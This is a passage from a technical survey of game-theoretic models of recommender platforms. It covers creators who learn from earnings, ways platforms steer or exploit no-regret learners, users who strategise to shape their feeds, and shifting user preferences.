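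Zhu and colleagues left open both this problem and the problem of slowly changing tastes. They call for a full game in which the platform, users and creators are "all strategic and maximizing their own utility".

### When the platform learns too slowly

A month later, Hu, Jagadeesan and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Content in Online Recommender Systems*, replaced the fixed function with creators who plan ahead. In each round a user arrives, and the platform assigns her to a creator based on the creators' earlier work, because it has no feedback yet on their new items. It uses a version of Hedge in which the creators are the actions. If all users have the same taste, the chance of choosing creator $j$ is proportional to $e^{\eta_t Q_j}$, where $Q_j$ is the total quality of $j$'s past items and $\eta_t$ is the step size. In a small share $\gamma$ of rounds, the platform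 instead chooses completely at random.

A creator earns 1 when the platform chooses them, and making an item of quality $q$ costs them $q^c$. Creators discount payments by a factor of $\delta<1$ per round. They choose their content for all $T$ rounds at the start. Hu and colleagues study the Nash equilibria of this game.

Effort today affects only later recommendations. If a creator puts no effort into the item for round $t$, they save $q^c$, and their chance of being chosen in each later round falls by at most $(1-\gamma)\eta_{t+1}q$. In equilibrium, skipping the effort can't be profitable, so

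$$q^c\le(1-\gamma)\,\eta_{t+1}\,q\,\big(\delta+\delta^2+\dots+\delta^{T-t}\big)$$

Dividing by $q$ gives a limit on quality when $c>1$:

$$q\le\left((1-\gamma)\,\eta_{t+1}\,\frac{\delta(1-\delta^{T-t})}{1-\delta}\right)^{1/(c-1)}$$

If $c=2$, $\delta=0.9$ and the platform rarely explores, quality far from the last round is at most about $9\eta$. With the standard step size $\eta=1/\sqrt t$, this bound is 0.9 after 100 rounds, 0.09 after 10,000 and 0.009 after a million. Hu and colleagues proved a similar decline for a version of Exp3, which observes only the items it recommends.

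Small steps keep Hedge's regret low when losses are unpredictable, but here they make good content hardly worth the effort for creators. The platform's external regret doesn't reveal the problem, because all the creators are making poor content and no single one would have been a much better choice in hindsight. Larger steps are not a simple fix, because the game may then have no equilibrium in which all creators follow the same plan without randomising.

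### Removing creators who fall short

Hu and colleagues restore effort with a threat. The platform still runs Hedge, but permanently stops recommending any creator whose quality falls below a threshold. To find the highest threshold that creators will accept, consider the second-to-last round. If all $P$ creators are still active and equally good, effort now secures a chance of $1/P$ in the last round, which is worth $\delta/P$ today. The threshold must therefore be just below

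$$q=\left(\frac{\delta}{P}\right)^{1/c}$$

In earlier rounds a creator has at least as much to lose. With ten creators, $c=2$ and $\delta=0.9$, all of them keep quality just below 0.30 until the final round, when they have nothing left to lose and stop making an effort.

When users have different tastes, creators' effort alone is not enough to serve them well. Suppose half of the users want sports and half want travel, $c=4$, and there are again ten creators with $\delta=0.9$. If the platform demands content that matches the average taste, average welfare is about 0.39. Hu and colleagues achieve higher welfare with a rule that gives each creator a separate standard. The platform sends each user to the active creator whose standard suits her best, and removes any creator who misses their standard.

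The best standards in this example give one creator all the sports fans and another all the travel fans. With half the audience guaranteed, each is willing to produce quality of up to $(0.9/2)^{1/4}\approx0.82$, which is also users' average welfare. The other eight creators get no audience. Quality is higher because the platform has restricted competition, which many creators would dislike. Welfare may also be well below the best possible, since the general upper limit that Hu and colleagues prove is about 1.73 here.

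These rules require the platform to see the quality of every item, including those it showed to nobody. In the 2026 version of the paper, Hu and colleagues leave open how to design such a rule for a platform that learns only from the items it recommends. Permanent removal also looks harsh when a platform must judge quality from clicks and likes, because one unlucky measurement could get a good creator removed.

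The threat of removal works only on creators who look ahead. External regret treats the platform's choices as fixed, and the platform makes each round's choice before anyone sees the new item. Making no effort is therefore always the best action by that measure, with or without the threat. A creator who learns by minimising external regret would stop making an effort and lose their audience, although policy regret would reveal the mistake.

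### Directing creators to neglected users

Platforms can also influence creators who don't plan ahead. In *User Welfare Optimization in Recommender Systems with Competing Content Creators* (Yao, Liao and colleagues, 2024), each creator tries a small random change to their content and keeps it if their payoff doesn't fall. These creators can get stuck because they don't know what users elsewhere want.

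The paper illustrates this with five creators and five users, with one user at the centre of a map of tastes and the other four around her. The best outcome, one creator for each user, is also an equilibrium. But in a simulation, two creators stayed at the centre, two served one outer user each, and the fifth settled between the remaining two users. Moving closer to either of them would have lost more reward from the central user than it gained. When the platform halved the reward for serving the central user, two creators moved out to the neglected users.

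Yao and colleagues turn this into a general method. The platform gives each group of users a weight, which starts at 1, and regularly updates it:

$$w_{\text{new}}=w\cdot e^{-a\bar\pi}$$

Here $\bar\pi$ is the group's average satisfaction and $a$ sets how fast the weights change. This is the Hedge update, with user groups in place of actions and satisfaction in place of loss. If one group's satisfaction stays at 0.9 and another's stays at 0.3, then with $a=0.5$ the second group's weight is about 4.5 times the first's after five updates. The platform then rescales the weights and keeps them between fixed limits.

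A platform can multiply creators' pay by these weights. It can also leave pay unchanged and give neglected groups longer lists of candidate items or more random recommendations, so that more creators discover them. In simulations with 2,000 users and 200 creators who all began near the largest group's taste, all three methods raised welfare. Longer lists worked best and improved every group's satisfaction. More randomness raised the average but made satisfaction more unequal.

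Yao and colleagues proved that a small step of the update raises welfare when there are many creators and the user groups are equal in size and have completely separate tastes. For other cases, they have only experimental evidence.

Yao and colleagues ran a three-week test on a large short-video platform. They paired 3% of users with 3% of creators in each of two groups, treatment and control, so that neither group saw the other's videos. They measured satisfaction by likes per view and updated the weights daily. Groups with higher weights could see a wider range of new videos. Likes per view rose by 1.13%, views of new videos by 0.76%, and the number of topics each user watched by 0.71%.

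Yao and colleagues take the results as a sign that many creators began to make content for niche groups. The test can't establish this, because the platform also changed which of the available videos people saw, and that alone might explain the gains. The number of popular creators active each day was 0.2% lower than in the control group in the first week and 0.48% higher in the third. These figures suggest that creators respond slowly, but they don't measure what kind of content creators made.

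### Estimating tastes that creators will copy

Platforms have to estimate users' tastes from limited data, and *Lower Bias, Higher Welfare* shows that competition changes how they should do it. In its model, the platform estimates a user's taste vector by ridge regression, which minimizes the error in fitting the user's ratings plus a penalty of $\lambda$ times the vector's squared length. A larger $\lambda$ makes the estimate less sensitive to random errors in ratings but pulls it towards zero, most strongly for topics with few ratings.

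Suppose a user has rated nine items on a popular trend and one niche item. Her true taste is 0.8 for the trend and 0.6 for the niche. Without any random error, the estimates would be:

| Penalty $\lambda$ | Estimated taste (trend, niche) | True relevance of content that copies the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80, 0.60 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.72, 0.30 | 0.97 |
| 10 | 0.38, 0.05 | 0.88 |

If only pure trend and pure niche items exist, the platform needs to know only which of the two she prefers, and a penalty helps it get this right. With no penalty, a niche rating that is 0.3 too high would give an estimate of 0.90 and lead the platform to show her the wrong item. At $\lambda=1$, the estimate would be 0.45, still below 0.72.

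Competing creators copy the estimate, so any distortion in it reduces what the user gets. *Lower Bias, Higher Welfare* proves that if ratings are noisy enough and there are many items, the best penalty for a user who prefers the trend is smaller under competition than with fixed content. As the number of items grows, the penalty needed with fixed content rises in proportion, while the best penalty under competition rises only slightly faster than the square root of that number. For users who prefer the niche, a small penalty is best in both cases.

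Simulations with several users gave similar results. When all users preferred the trend, penalties of 10 or more were best with fixed content, but with competing creators the best penalty was between 0 and 1, depending on how the platform paid them. Smaller penalties also worked better under competition on film ratings from MovieLens and video ratings from Amazon. However, the platform in this model estimates tastes once, from the content that existed before creators reacted. The study doesn't consider a platform that keeps updating its estimates from the content that creators make in response.

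### Leading a no-regret learner

A platform may not know which learning method a creator uses. In *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019) ask how much one player, the leader, can earn if it knows only that the other player is a no-regret learner.

They compare the leader's earnings with the Stackelberg value. This is what the leader would earn by publicly committing to the best strategy, given that the other player then chooses their best response and breaks ties in the leader's favour. In the example with the cheap and the good video, a platform restricted to return-based contracts would commit to a share of 0.50 and keep 0.50.

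Deng and colleagues proved that the leader can get arbitrarily close to this value per round in the long run. The leader does this by changing its strategy slightly so that the desired response is strictly better than all others. At a share of 0.55, for instance, the creator earns 0.25 from a good video and 0.22 from a cheap one, so each cheap video adds 0.03 to the creator's regret. A creator with a regret of 100 after 100,000 rounds can have made at most about 3,300 cheap videos.

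The theorem requires the learner to have no weakly dominated action, an action that some alternative always equals or beats. Otherwise the leader might be unable to make the desired response strictly best for the learner. A platform that can pay for specific features largely avoids this problem, because it can make any content it recognises worth producing.

Whether a leader can do better than the Stackelberg value depends on how the other player learns. The leader can't do better against a learner with no swap regret, a stricter standard than no external regret. Swap regret is how much more a player would have earned by replacing every use of each action with another, choosing a separate replacement for each action. This limits the leader because, across the rounds in which the learner chose any given action, that action must be close to the best response to the leader's average strategy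 in those rounds. The leader therefore can't have earned more than the Stackelberg value on average. Deng and colleagues also proved that the leader can't do better in games where the two players' payoffs always add up to the same amount, or if the learner has only two actions.

Hedge and Exp3 do not give this protection when there are more than two actions. They are mean-based, meaning they nearly always choose an action whose total payoff so far is close to the highest. Deng and colleagues constructed a game with a Stackelberg value of 0 in which the leader averages almost 1 per round against any mean-based learner by playing one action in the first half of the rounds and another in the second.

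### Living off a creator's good memories

The same trick works with contracts. Guruganesh, Kolumbus and colleagues (2024), in *Contracting with a Learning Agent*, study an agent who repeatedly chooses how hard to work, and their main example translates easily to a creator. A successful video earns the platform 1 and an unsuccessful one earns 0:

| Creator makes | Cost | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
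| No effort | 0 | 0 |
| A decent video | 1/6 | 1/2 |
| An excellent video | 1/2 | 1 |

If the platform always pays the same share of its earnings, it can keep at most 1/3 per round. It reaches this maximum by paying either 1/3 for success, which is just enough to get decent videos, or 2/3, which is just enough to get excellent ones.

Now suppose the platform pays slightly more than 2/3 for the first 600 of 1,200 rounds and then nothing. A mean-based creator compares what each option would have earned in total:

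| After round | No effort | Decent video | Excellent video |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 0 | 100 | just over 100 |
| 900 | 0 | 50 | −50 |
| 1,200 | 0 | 0 | −200 |

When the pay stops, the creator soon switches from excellent videos to decent ones. They keep making decent ones without pay for almost all the remaining rounds, because the gains from the paid rounds still outweigh the losses from the unpaid ones. The creator ends up with nothing, while the platform earns about 200 in the first half and 300 in the second. Its total is 500, compared with 400 under the best fixed contract.

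Guruganesh and colleagues call this a free-fall contract. They proved that when a leader pays a mean-based agent a share of its earnings and may change the share at any time, some free-fall contract is the best the leader can do. In some other examples, the agent also does better than under the best fixed contract. A leader can't exploit agents with no swap regret in this way.

The strategy depends on the platform knowing when the relationship will end. If the creator in the example stays past round 1,200, making no effort becomes the best option on their record, and the platform gets nothing. Guruganesh and colleagues proved that the leader's guaranteed advantage shrinks towards zero as the range of possible end dates widens. A creator who gives recent earnings more weight would stop working much sooner.

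A leader who doesn't know the learner's payoffs also has to test strategies to find a good one. Against a mean-based learner, the leader may have to play a new strategy long enough to outweigh everything that came before, so each test may take longer than the last. *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* (2023) gives a game in which finding the Stackelberg strategy against some mean-based learners takes a number of rounds exponential in the number of actions. The number grows only polynomially against any learner with no swap regret.

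### Steering several creators at once

Deng and colleagues' guarantee covers a single learner and no longer holds with two. In *Playing against no-regret players*, D'Andrea (2022) gives an example in which two learners each earn 1 if they choose the same one of two options. The leader earns 1 only if both choose the second, and can't influence them. If the learners start with the first option, they can stay there forever without regret. The leader then earns 0, although its Stackelberg value is 1 assuming the learners settle on the equilibrium it prefers.

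Even assuming the leader's least favourite Nash equilibrium can be too optimistic. In another of D'Andrea's games, that assumption gives the leader a value of 0, but two no-regret learners can cycle in a way that leaves it with −1/3 per round. D'Andrea proved that against learners with no internal regret, a standard close to no swap regret, the leader can secure the value of committing to a strategy and then getting the worst correlated equilibrium among the learners. For creators with only low external regret, the safe assumption is the worst coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE).

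A platform has an advantage over D'Andrea's leader because it can pay each creator according to what everyone does. In *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium*, Zhang, Farina and colleagues (2023) use such payments to move learners to an equilibrium the platform chooses. The payments are meant to make the desired action strictly best for each player, whatever the others do.

An earlier example shows how this works. The platform paid the best creator on each topic for their lead over the runner-up, and two creators got stuck on their weaker topics, A on travel and B on sports. Their payoffs were:

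| | B posts sports | B posts travel |
|---|---|---|
| **A posts sports** | 0.20, 0 | 0.50, 0.50 |
| **A posts travel** | 0.30, 0.30 | 0, 0.20 |

To move the creators to their stronger topics, the platform promises A an extra 0.20 whenever both post sports, and B an extra 0.20 whenever both post travel. If B posts sports, A now earns 0.40 from sports and 0.30 from travel. If B posts travel, A earns 0.50 from sports and nothing from travel. A therefore always earns more from sports, and by the same reasoning B always earns more from travel.

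Once both creators have switched, the platform pays nothing extra. Each round that A spends on travel adds at least 0.10 to its regret, so if each creator's regret is at most 100, neither is expected to spend more than 1,000 rounds on the wrong topic. The extra payments then total at most 400, or 0.004 per round over 100,000 rounds.

Some equilibria are less stable because a player would do equally well with another action. The platform then has to pay a small bonus $b$ for the desired action in every round. If average regret is about $T^{-1/2}$, players choose other actions in at most a fraction $T^{-1/2}/b$ of rounds. A larger bonus moves them faster but costs more, and the two effects balance at $b=T^{-1/4}$. Zhang and colleagues proved that the average payment and the average distance from the target both shrink at this rate. A fixed total budget isn't enough, because a no-regret learner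 can ignore any fixed sum over a long run.

If the target equilibrium requires players to randomise, payments alone may not be enough. The platform must also be able to send private recommendations, like the referee in a CCE. Zhang and colleagues give a version that computes the best equilibrium while steering players towards it, at the slower rate of $T^{-1/6}$.

Steering creators toward an outcome is cheap only if that outcome is already an equilibrium. In the sports and travel game with 70% sports fans, the travel creator gains 0.05 by switching to sports, so the platform would have to pay that creator at least 0.05 in every round, forever, to stay in travel. A reward rule that makes welfare a potential function for the game avoids these permanent payments. The best outcome is then always an equilibrium, so the platform would only have to pay creators to get there.

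### What a platform with many creators can rely on

Large platforms easily meet some of these conditions. They record every post and can make a creator's pay depend on the content, the audience and even what rivals do. They also have far more data about demand than any creator.

Platforms know much less about creators' payoffs. A platform can't see how much work a video took, what a sponsor paid for it or whether its maker prefers travel to sports. In the steering example, an unseen benefit of just over 0.10 from travel would be enough to make the promised payment ineffective when both creators would otherwise post sports. Larger promises would leave more room for error but make the adjustment period more expensive.

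Steering may also be expensive with many creators, because it pays players when others depart from the plan, and somebody nearly always will. If 1,000 creators each independently try something else in 1% of rounds, a round in which everyone follows the plan is extremely rare. The payments could still be small, since one creator's experiment may hardly affect the others. But Zhang and colleagues' bounds contain constants that grow with the size of the game, and they don't show that the cost would be acceptable on a platform with millions of creators.

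How creators learn is also uncertain. Steering assumes only that creators have low external regret, which makes it more credible than a free-fall contract that relies on mean-based learning and a known end date. But the field evidence on likes and comments doesn't establish even low regret. Creators who plan ahead might deliberately post content the platform doesn't want if they expected it to offer them more to change.

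Finally, the guarantees for leading and steering learners assume that the underlying game stays the same. Suppose travel fans grow from 50% to 70% of the audience in the steering example. When B posts sports, A now earns 0.42 from travel but only 0.32 from sports, even with the promised 0.20. The promise no longer guarantees that sports is A's better choice, so the platform would have to keep recalculating its payments as tastes change.

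## Users who act to shape their own recommendations

When a user clicks on a video, she changes what the platform will show her later. Users in the models so far ignore this effect. They click on what they like, and platforms and creators treat the clicks as a record of their tastes. *Unveiling User Satisfaction and Creator Productivity Trade-Offs in Recommendation Platforms* (2024) lets creators choose how much to post, but it treats users as traffic that the platform divides among creators.

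A user becomes a player in the game when she considers how her actions will affect later recommendations. She might skip a video she would enjoy to avoid being shown more like it, or "like" a mediocre song because she wants to hear more from that band.

### Skipping comedies to get better horror

*User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms* (Cen, Ilyas and Mądry, 2023) models a user's attempts to shape her recommendations as a repeated game between her and the platform. The platform first announces its algorithm. In each round it recommends an item, the user responds, and the platform updates its belief about what kind of user she is.

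A naive user gives whichever response benefits her most at that moment, so she behaves the same way under every algorithm. A strategic user predicts what the platform will eventually infer about her from each way she could behave. She then chooses her behaviour by weighing the quality of the resulting feed against anything she loses by acting against her immediate preferences.

In their main example, the platform earns 1 per click. The user gains 1 by clicking on a film she likes and loses 1 by clicking on one she dislikes. The platform recognises only three kinds of user: those who like horror, those who like comedy and those who like everything. Suppose the platform has ten horror films and ten comedies, and the user likes eight of the horror films and four of the comedies.

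Suppose a user likes eight of a platform's ten horror films and four of its ten comedies. If she clicks on everything she likes, the platform infers from her clicks on both genres that she likes everything, and it shows her all 20 films equally often. She likes 60% of them. If she skips every comedy, including the four she likes, the platform classifies her as a horror fan and shows her almost nothing but horror, of which she likes 80%. Her average payoff rises from 0.60 to 0.80, and so does the platform's.

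Strategic behaviour helps the platform in this example because its three categories are too crude to describe the user, and she steers the platform to the category that serves her best. Cen and colleagues proved that the platform never loses from such behaviour in this example, provided it keeps its algorithm fixed. The same is true in general if the user and the platform have identical payoffs, but it is not guaranteed if their interests conflict.

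Her behavior causes a problem when the platform considers changing its algorithm, for example by removing toxic films. These include five of the horror films she likes and all six comedies she dislikes. Her record contains no clicks on comedies, so the platform expects to keep showing her horror. She likes only three of the five remaining horror films, so it predicts that her click rate will fall from 80% to 60%. In fact, she would start clicking only on comedies. She likes all four that remain, so her click rate would rise to 100%. The platform might therefore reject a change that would benefit them both.

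Cen and colleagues proved that such errors can be nearly as large as the whole range of possible payoffs, even if the new algorithm is almost identical to the old one and the platform has a very flexible model of users. This is a worst case, because they chose the user's payoffs and the new algorithm to make the prediction fail. Adding more categories of user can also backfire, since it may remove the misunderstanding a user relied on to get a good feed. If users are naive, a platform that models them in enough detail can predict accurately.

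Cen and colleagues therefore want platforms to make honest behaviour worthwhile. They call an algorithm trustworthy if the user has no reason to strategise and her long-run payoff from naive behaviour is above some minimum. Without the minimum, a feed of videos that everybody hates would count as trustworthy, because it gives users no reason to strategise. One of their suggestions is to offer several algorithms, so that the user in the example could choose a horror feed without having to hide her interest in a few comedies.

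### Why a minority might avoid the mainstream

That model has only one user, but real platforms judge each person partly by how similar people behave. Haupt, Hadfield-Menell and Podimata (2023), in *Recommending to Strategic Users*, study a population with different tastes:

1. The platform commits to a rule that decides what a user will be shown later, given what she has watched.
2. In a "cold start" phase, a new user sees a random mix of content and decides how much of each type to watch.
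3. The platform applies its rule and recommends one type of content from then on.

Let $\theta_j$ be the share of type $j$ items that she likes, $a_j$ the share that she watches and $p_j$ the average number she is offered. Watching an item is worth 1 if she likes it and −1 if she doesn't. Her expected payoff in the cold start is

$$\sum_j p_j\big(2\min\{\theta_j,a_j\}-a_j\big)$$

which is highest when she watches exactly what she likes ($a_j=\theta_j$). If the platform then recommends type $x$, she gets a further $\theta_x\,\delta/(1-\delta)$, where $\delta$ is her discount factor. The platform wants the same things as the user, so any harm comes from misunderstanding.

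Haupt and colleagues' example has majority, minority and mainstream content. Majority users like majority content, minority users like minority content, and nearly everyone likes mainstream content. Suppose minority users make up 45% of the population, the cold start offers an average of one-third of an item of each type, and later recommendations count twice as much as the cold start. The platform assumes that what people watch reflects what they actually like.

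In equilibrium, minority users never watch mainstream content. The platform therefore treats anyone who has watched mainstream content but no minority content as a majority user. It shows minority content to users who have watched nothing, because minority users skip more and so are slightly more likely to be in that group.

For a minority user, watching mainstream items would add about 0.33 to her cold-start payoff. But she would have a 20% chance of seeing at least one mainstream item and no minority item, in which case the platform would take her for a majority user, lowering her payoff by 2. The expected loss of 0.41 exceeds the gain, so she skips the mainstream items. This is wasteful, since the platform could have pleased nearly all users by recommending mainstream content to everyone. It doesn't learn this because minority users never watch mainstream content.

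In Haupt and colleagues' model, minority users also watch minority items that they dislike. This gains them nothing under the rule above, because the platform already recognises anyone who skips all other items as a minority user. It can help them if the platform instead treats a blank record as a sign of majority taste. Watching a disliked item then lowers a user's utility by 1, but there is about a 72% chance that it will be the only minority item she watches, so it adds about 1.43 to her expected utility from later recommendations.

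When there are only two kinds of user, people who change what they watch to influence their recommendations also make things worse for others like them. They make their group's tastes look more extreme than they are, so the platform may not recognise members who behave more moderately. Each user would do at least as well if the rest of their group watched according to their real tastes.

The best solution would be for the platform to allow for users' distortions when choosing its rule. But it would need to know people's true tastes, and most of its data come from users who may be strategising. Haupt and colleagues therefore propose three simpler remedies:

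- The platform can give minority users more weight than their numbers suggest, so that it needs less evidence to recognise one. It may then misclassify more majority users.
- It can promise to ignore what people watch in the mainstream category, like an automatic incognito mode. Minority users can then enjoy that content freely, but the platform has less information about them.
- It can choose cold-start items that more people like or that separate the groups more clearly. These aims often conflict, because an item that everybody likes reveals little about who is watching.

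### An experiment with a music player

Haupt and colleagues surveyed 100 TikTok users in the United States, and about 60 said they did something to influence their feeds. To observe this behaviour directly, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues built a music player and recruited 750 people to use it (*Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, 2024). They analysed data from 657 after excluding those who had technical problems, failed attention checks or behaved very unusually.

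Each participant had two five-minute listening sessions and could like, dislike, skip or restart songs. The researchers told a random half of them that they would get personalised recommendations at the end, and told the others that the study was about the general population's taste in music. Before the second session, they also randomly divided participants into three groups. They told one group that the algorithm would give more weight to likes and dislikes, told another that it would give more weight to listening time, and gave the third no such information. The music player actually chose songs at random throughout, so differences in behaviour couldn't come from differences in recommendations.

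People told that likes mattered rated an average of 11.7 songs, about 80% more than the 6.4 rated by people told that listening time mattered. Compared with the group that got no information, the first group rated 2.9 more songs and the second 3.0 fewer. People in the listening-time group may also have varied their listening times more from song to song, but this difference wasn't statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

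Promising people recommendations also led them to rate 3.6 more songs, make 3.0 more skips within the first five seconds of a song and click other controls 6.9 more times. They listened to each song for roughly 18% less time, which suggests that they were sacrificing some enjoyment to give the algorithm more information.

Cen and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that participants were simply doing what they thought the researchers wanted. Nobody told participants that the player recorded clicks on other controls, yet those clicks increased when people expected recommendations. People in the listening-time group rated fewer songs, although their instructions didn't mention ratings. The promise of recommendations also led people under 35 to make 5.6 more fast skips, but older people only 1.3 more, a difference the instructions can't explain.

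One result fits the strategic explanation less well. If participants were trying to improve their recommendations, information about the algorithm should have affected them more when they expected to receive recommendations, but Cen and colleagues found no significant sign of this. The researchers suggest that participants may have been following habits from Spotify. Some may also have taken the information as a hint about how to do the task. The effect of promising recommendations is therefore better evidence of strategic behaviour than the effect of the information about likes.

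After the experiment, Cen and colleagues asked whether participants ever tried to "talk" to their algorithms or "hide" things from them. About 47% described doing so, 28% did not, and the other answers were unclear. These figures are rough because ChatGPT classified the answers in ten separate sessions, and the 47% has a standard deviation of 19 percentage points. The question also gave examples of strategic behaviour, which may have encouraged people to say yes.

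The individual answers still show how people try to shape their recommendations. Some participants avoided liking songs they enjoyed because they didn't want too many similar ones. Others kept several YouTube accounts or used private browsing. One participant hated a Blink-182 song but gave it a like to get more punk, explaining that "sometimes you gotta play along with the algorithm".

### The case that users rarely strategise

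Boutilier and colleagues expect strategic behaviour by users to be "relatively limited", if it exists at all. Part of the disagreement is about what "strategic" means. For them, an action is strategic if it anticipates how others will react. In their view, a listener who plays a mediocre track to hear more of an artist is only planning ahead, as long as she believes that the platform follows a fixed rule or is trying to serve her. She would be acting strategically if she thought the platform was pushing certain content on her and tried to stop it.

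By this definition, most of what Cen and colleagues observed isn't strategic. But behavior that isn't strategic in this sense can still distort the platform's data. In both the horror example and the minority example, the platform follows a rule announced in advance and users merely plan around it, yet their clicks give a false picture of their tastes.

Boutilier and colleagues also argue that recommender systems are too complicated for users to think through fully. The music experiment doesn't contradict this, because the researchers told participants what the algorithm would base its recommendations on. Haupt and colleagues' survey supports their argument. When asked what they would watch to see less make-up content, most TikTok users in the survey chose American football or weightlifting. More than half of respondents justified such choices by associating content with men or women. People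 with such rough theories are unlikely to work out an equilibrium, but they can still distort their clicks.

When users do strategise, Boutilier and colleagues expect them mostly to cooperate, for example by promoting a favourite musician. They also expect the incentive to strategise to weaken as platforms explain their recommendations and let users state their preferences directly. Many of the survey answers describe attempts to help the algorithm, but one participant deliberately liked and disliked the wrong YouTube videos to stay unpredictable.

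How common such behaviour is on real platforms is still uncertain. Cen and colleagues measured average effects over a few minutes, which can't show how many people strategised or whether they would keep doing so for months. They also didn't test whether strategising gets people better recommendations.

### How much foresight it takes

Many people who watch things they later regret need self-control as well as planning to steer an algorithm. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) divides each user's decision in two. A deliberate side decides whether to start a video, and an impulsive side decides how long to stay. The platform wants to maximise viewing time and knows how each group of users behaves.

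Suppose a useful video is worth $r_b=1$ to her and a tempting one is worth $r_a=0.8$, but she watches the tempting one for twice as long. If enough other users truly prefer tempting videos, the platform shows her one first. She can refuse it and get nothing this time, and the platform then learns what kind of user she is and switches to useful videos. If she discounts each later recommendation by a factor of $\gamma$, refusing pays when

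$$\frac{\gamma\,r_b}{1-\gamma}>\frac{r_a}{1-\gamma},\qquad\text{or equivalently}\qquad \frac{1}{1-\gamma}>\frac{r_b}{r_b-r_a}$$

She cares about roughly the next $1/(1-\gamma)$ recommendations. This number must be more than 5 here, and would have to be more than 20 if the tempting video were worth 0.95. A user who looks less far ahead keeps accepting tempting videos, which serves the platform's goal instead of her own.

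A small button for showing disinterest makes steering easier, even if pressing it is a slight nuisance. Without it, she has to refuse the tempting video outright to reveal her type. With it, she can press the button and still accept such videos up to about half the time, which is the point at which they would earn the platform no more viewing time than useful ones. If pressing the button costs her $c=0.05$, the threshold falls from 5 to

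$$\frac{r_b-(0.5\,r_a-c)}{r_b-r_a}=\frac{1-0.35}{0.2}=3.25$$

Shirali assumes users know what each kind of content is worth to them. Someone who doesn't realise that tempting videos are a poor use of her time has no reason to press the button.

Users can also change their ratings to improve other people's recommendations. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (2025) studies a recommender that learns from many people's ratings but explores little. If everyone rates honestly, majority users get their favourite items while minority users get popular items they don't like. The paper gives conditions under which majority users can improve the minority's recommendations, without making anyone's worse, by giving higher ratings to items the minority prefers.

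### What creators learn from these clicks

No model appears to combine strategic users with creators who learn from their earnings. Haupt and colleagues leave creators to future work, and Shirali lists the absence of creators as a limitation. The two behaviours affect each other, because creators learn what people want from the same clicks that users adjust to shape their recommendations.

The sports and travel game shows how much this can matter. Suppose 60% of users want sports, 40% want travel, and the two creators earn from clicks. If everyone clicks honestly, a lone travel creator earns 0.40 but would earn only 0.30 by joining the rival in sports, so the creator stays in travel and all users get something they like.

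Suppose travel fans skip 30% of the travel videos they would enjoy, to keep travel from taking over their feeds. A creator who makes travel videos then gets only $0.40\times0.70=0.28$ in clicks. Sports is now the better choice whatever the rival does, so creators with low regret both end up making sports videos. Travel fans get no travel videos, though they wanted only slightly fewer, and welfare falls to 0.60. The same outcome follows whenever fans skip more than 25% of these videos. The creators' regret doesn't reflect the lost welfare because it is calculated from the clicks they receive, and sports gets them the most.

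Users can also exaggerate their interest in a topic, and this can raise welfare. With 70% sports fans and 30% travel fans, honest clicks lead both creators to choose sports, where each earns 0.35. But if travel fans replay and like travel videos often enough to raise a travel creator's earnings by more than a sixth, travel pays more than sports. One creator then serves each group, and welfare rises from 0.70 to 1.00. In the music experiment, a short message about the algorithm raised or lowered the number of ratings by about a third. That doesn't show that users would favour or neglect a particular topic by as much, but shifts of this size are plausible.

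Users may also change their behaviour as the supply of content changes. In the 60–40 case, travel fans have no reason to hold back clicks once travel videos have disappeared. If a creator posts one, they all click, and travel pays 0.40 again. When travel videos become plentiful, fans start skipping them and the creator stops making them. Policy regret would count the fans' reaction, which external regret misses, but the creator would have to know why clicks had changed. If travel earnings fall from 0.40 to 0.28, the creator can't tell whether fans are holding back clicks or have lost interest in travel.

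## How user preferences move, and whether recommendations move them

Travel fans may also click less because they have lost interest in travel. A separate line of research, most of it from 2021 onwards, models such changes in taste. These models usually hold the available content fixed, so they include the platform and its users but not creators.

Exogenous drift is change in tastes that no player causes. For example, interest in skiing rises every winter, and new parents start looking for videos about sleep. Endogenous drift comes from the recommendations, as when someone starts to enjoy cookery after watching a few cookery videos that appeared in her feed. A platform can only adapt to exogenous drift, but its choices cause endogenous drift whether or not it intends them to.

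### Changed behaviour without changed taste

Platforms see clicks and watch time, and both can change while tastes stay the same. Dean and colleagues illustrate this with boredom. A user watches each video for a time equal to its quality times her attention. After each video, her attention halves and then rises by that video's quality. If every video has quality 1, her attention settles at 2 and she watches each for, say, 2 minutes. After a single video of quality 0.5, her attention is 1.5, so she watches the next video of quality 1 for 25% less time, even though she likes such videos as much as before.

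A recommendation can also change what people believe about an item. *The Informational Role of Online Recommendations* (2022) reports an experiment on the film site MovieLens in which recommendations raised consumption by more than exposure alone could explain. Someone may watch a film because a recommendation leads her to expect to like it, even if her tastes haven't changed.

Finally, the platform's estimate of a user's tastes can change. In *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) studied a campaign that backfired at a large Chinese short-video platform. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded short videos telling viewers to go to bed. For about a week in 2022, the platform boosted these videos between 1 and 5 a.m. for a random 10% of its users. Once one of the videos had appeared in a user's feed, the platform stopped boosting them for that user.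 The study compared 100,000 users from the boosted group with 100,000 others. Night-time use was 14.75% higher in the boosted group during the campaign and still 3.6% higher eight weeks later.

Luo and colleagues argue that the clip changed the platform's estimate of people's tastes. In their account, people's reactions revealed an interest in entertainment that the platform had underrated, so the platform rearranged their feeds to match. It's hard to believe that one clip of under thirty seconds changed the tastes themselves for two months. In the following weeks, the share of gaming videos in these people's feeds was about 4% higher than in the control group's, and the share of videos about books was about 2% lower. The categories that gained most tended to be those already popular with fans of celebrity content. This evidence is indirect, because a real change in taste would also have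 changed people's clicks, and then their feeds.

Without such an accident, a wrong estimate can last. A platform that rarely shows a user celebrity videos gets little evidence that she would like them. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca, 2026) describes a similar loop for whole groups, in which users whom the platform understands poorly get worse recommendations and so engage less.

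### Moving towards what you like

Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, model real changes in taste. They took their update rule from earlier work on political opinions. People move towards content they like and away from content they dislike, and the stronger their reaction, the further they move. If $p_t$ is the user's taste and $q_t$ the item she sees, both vectors of length 1, then

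$$\tilde p_{t+1}=p_t+\eta_t\,(p_t^\top q_t)\,q_t,\qquad p_{t+1}=\frac{\tilde p_{t+1}}{\|\tilde p_{t+1}\|}$$

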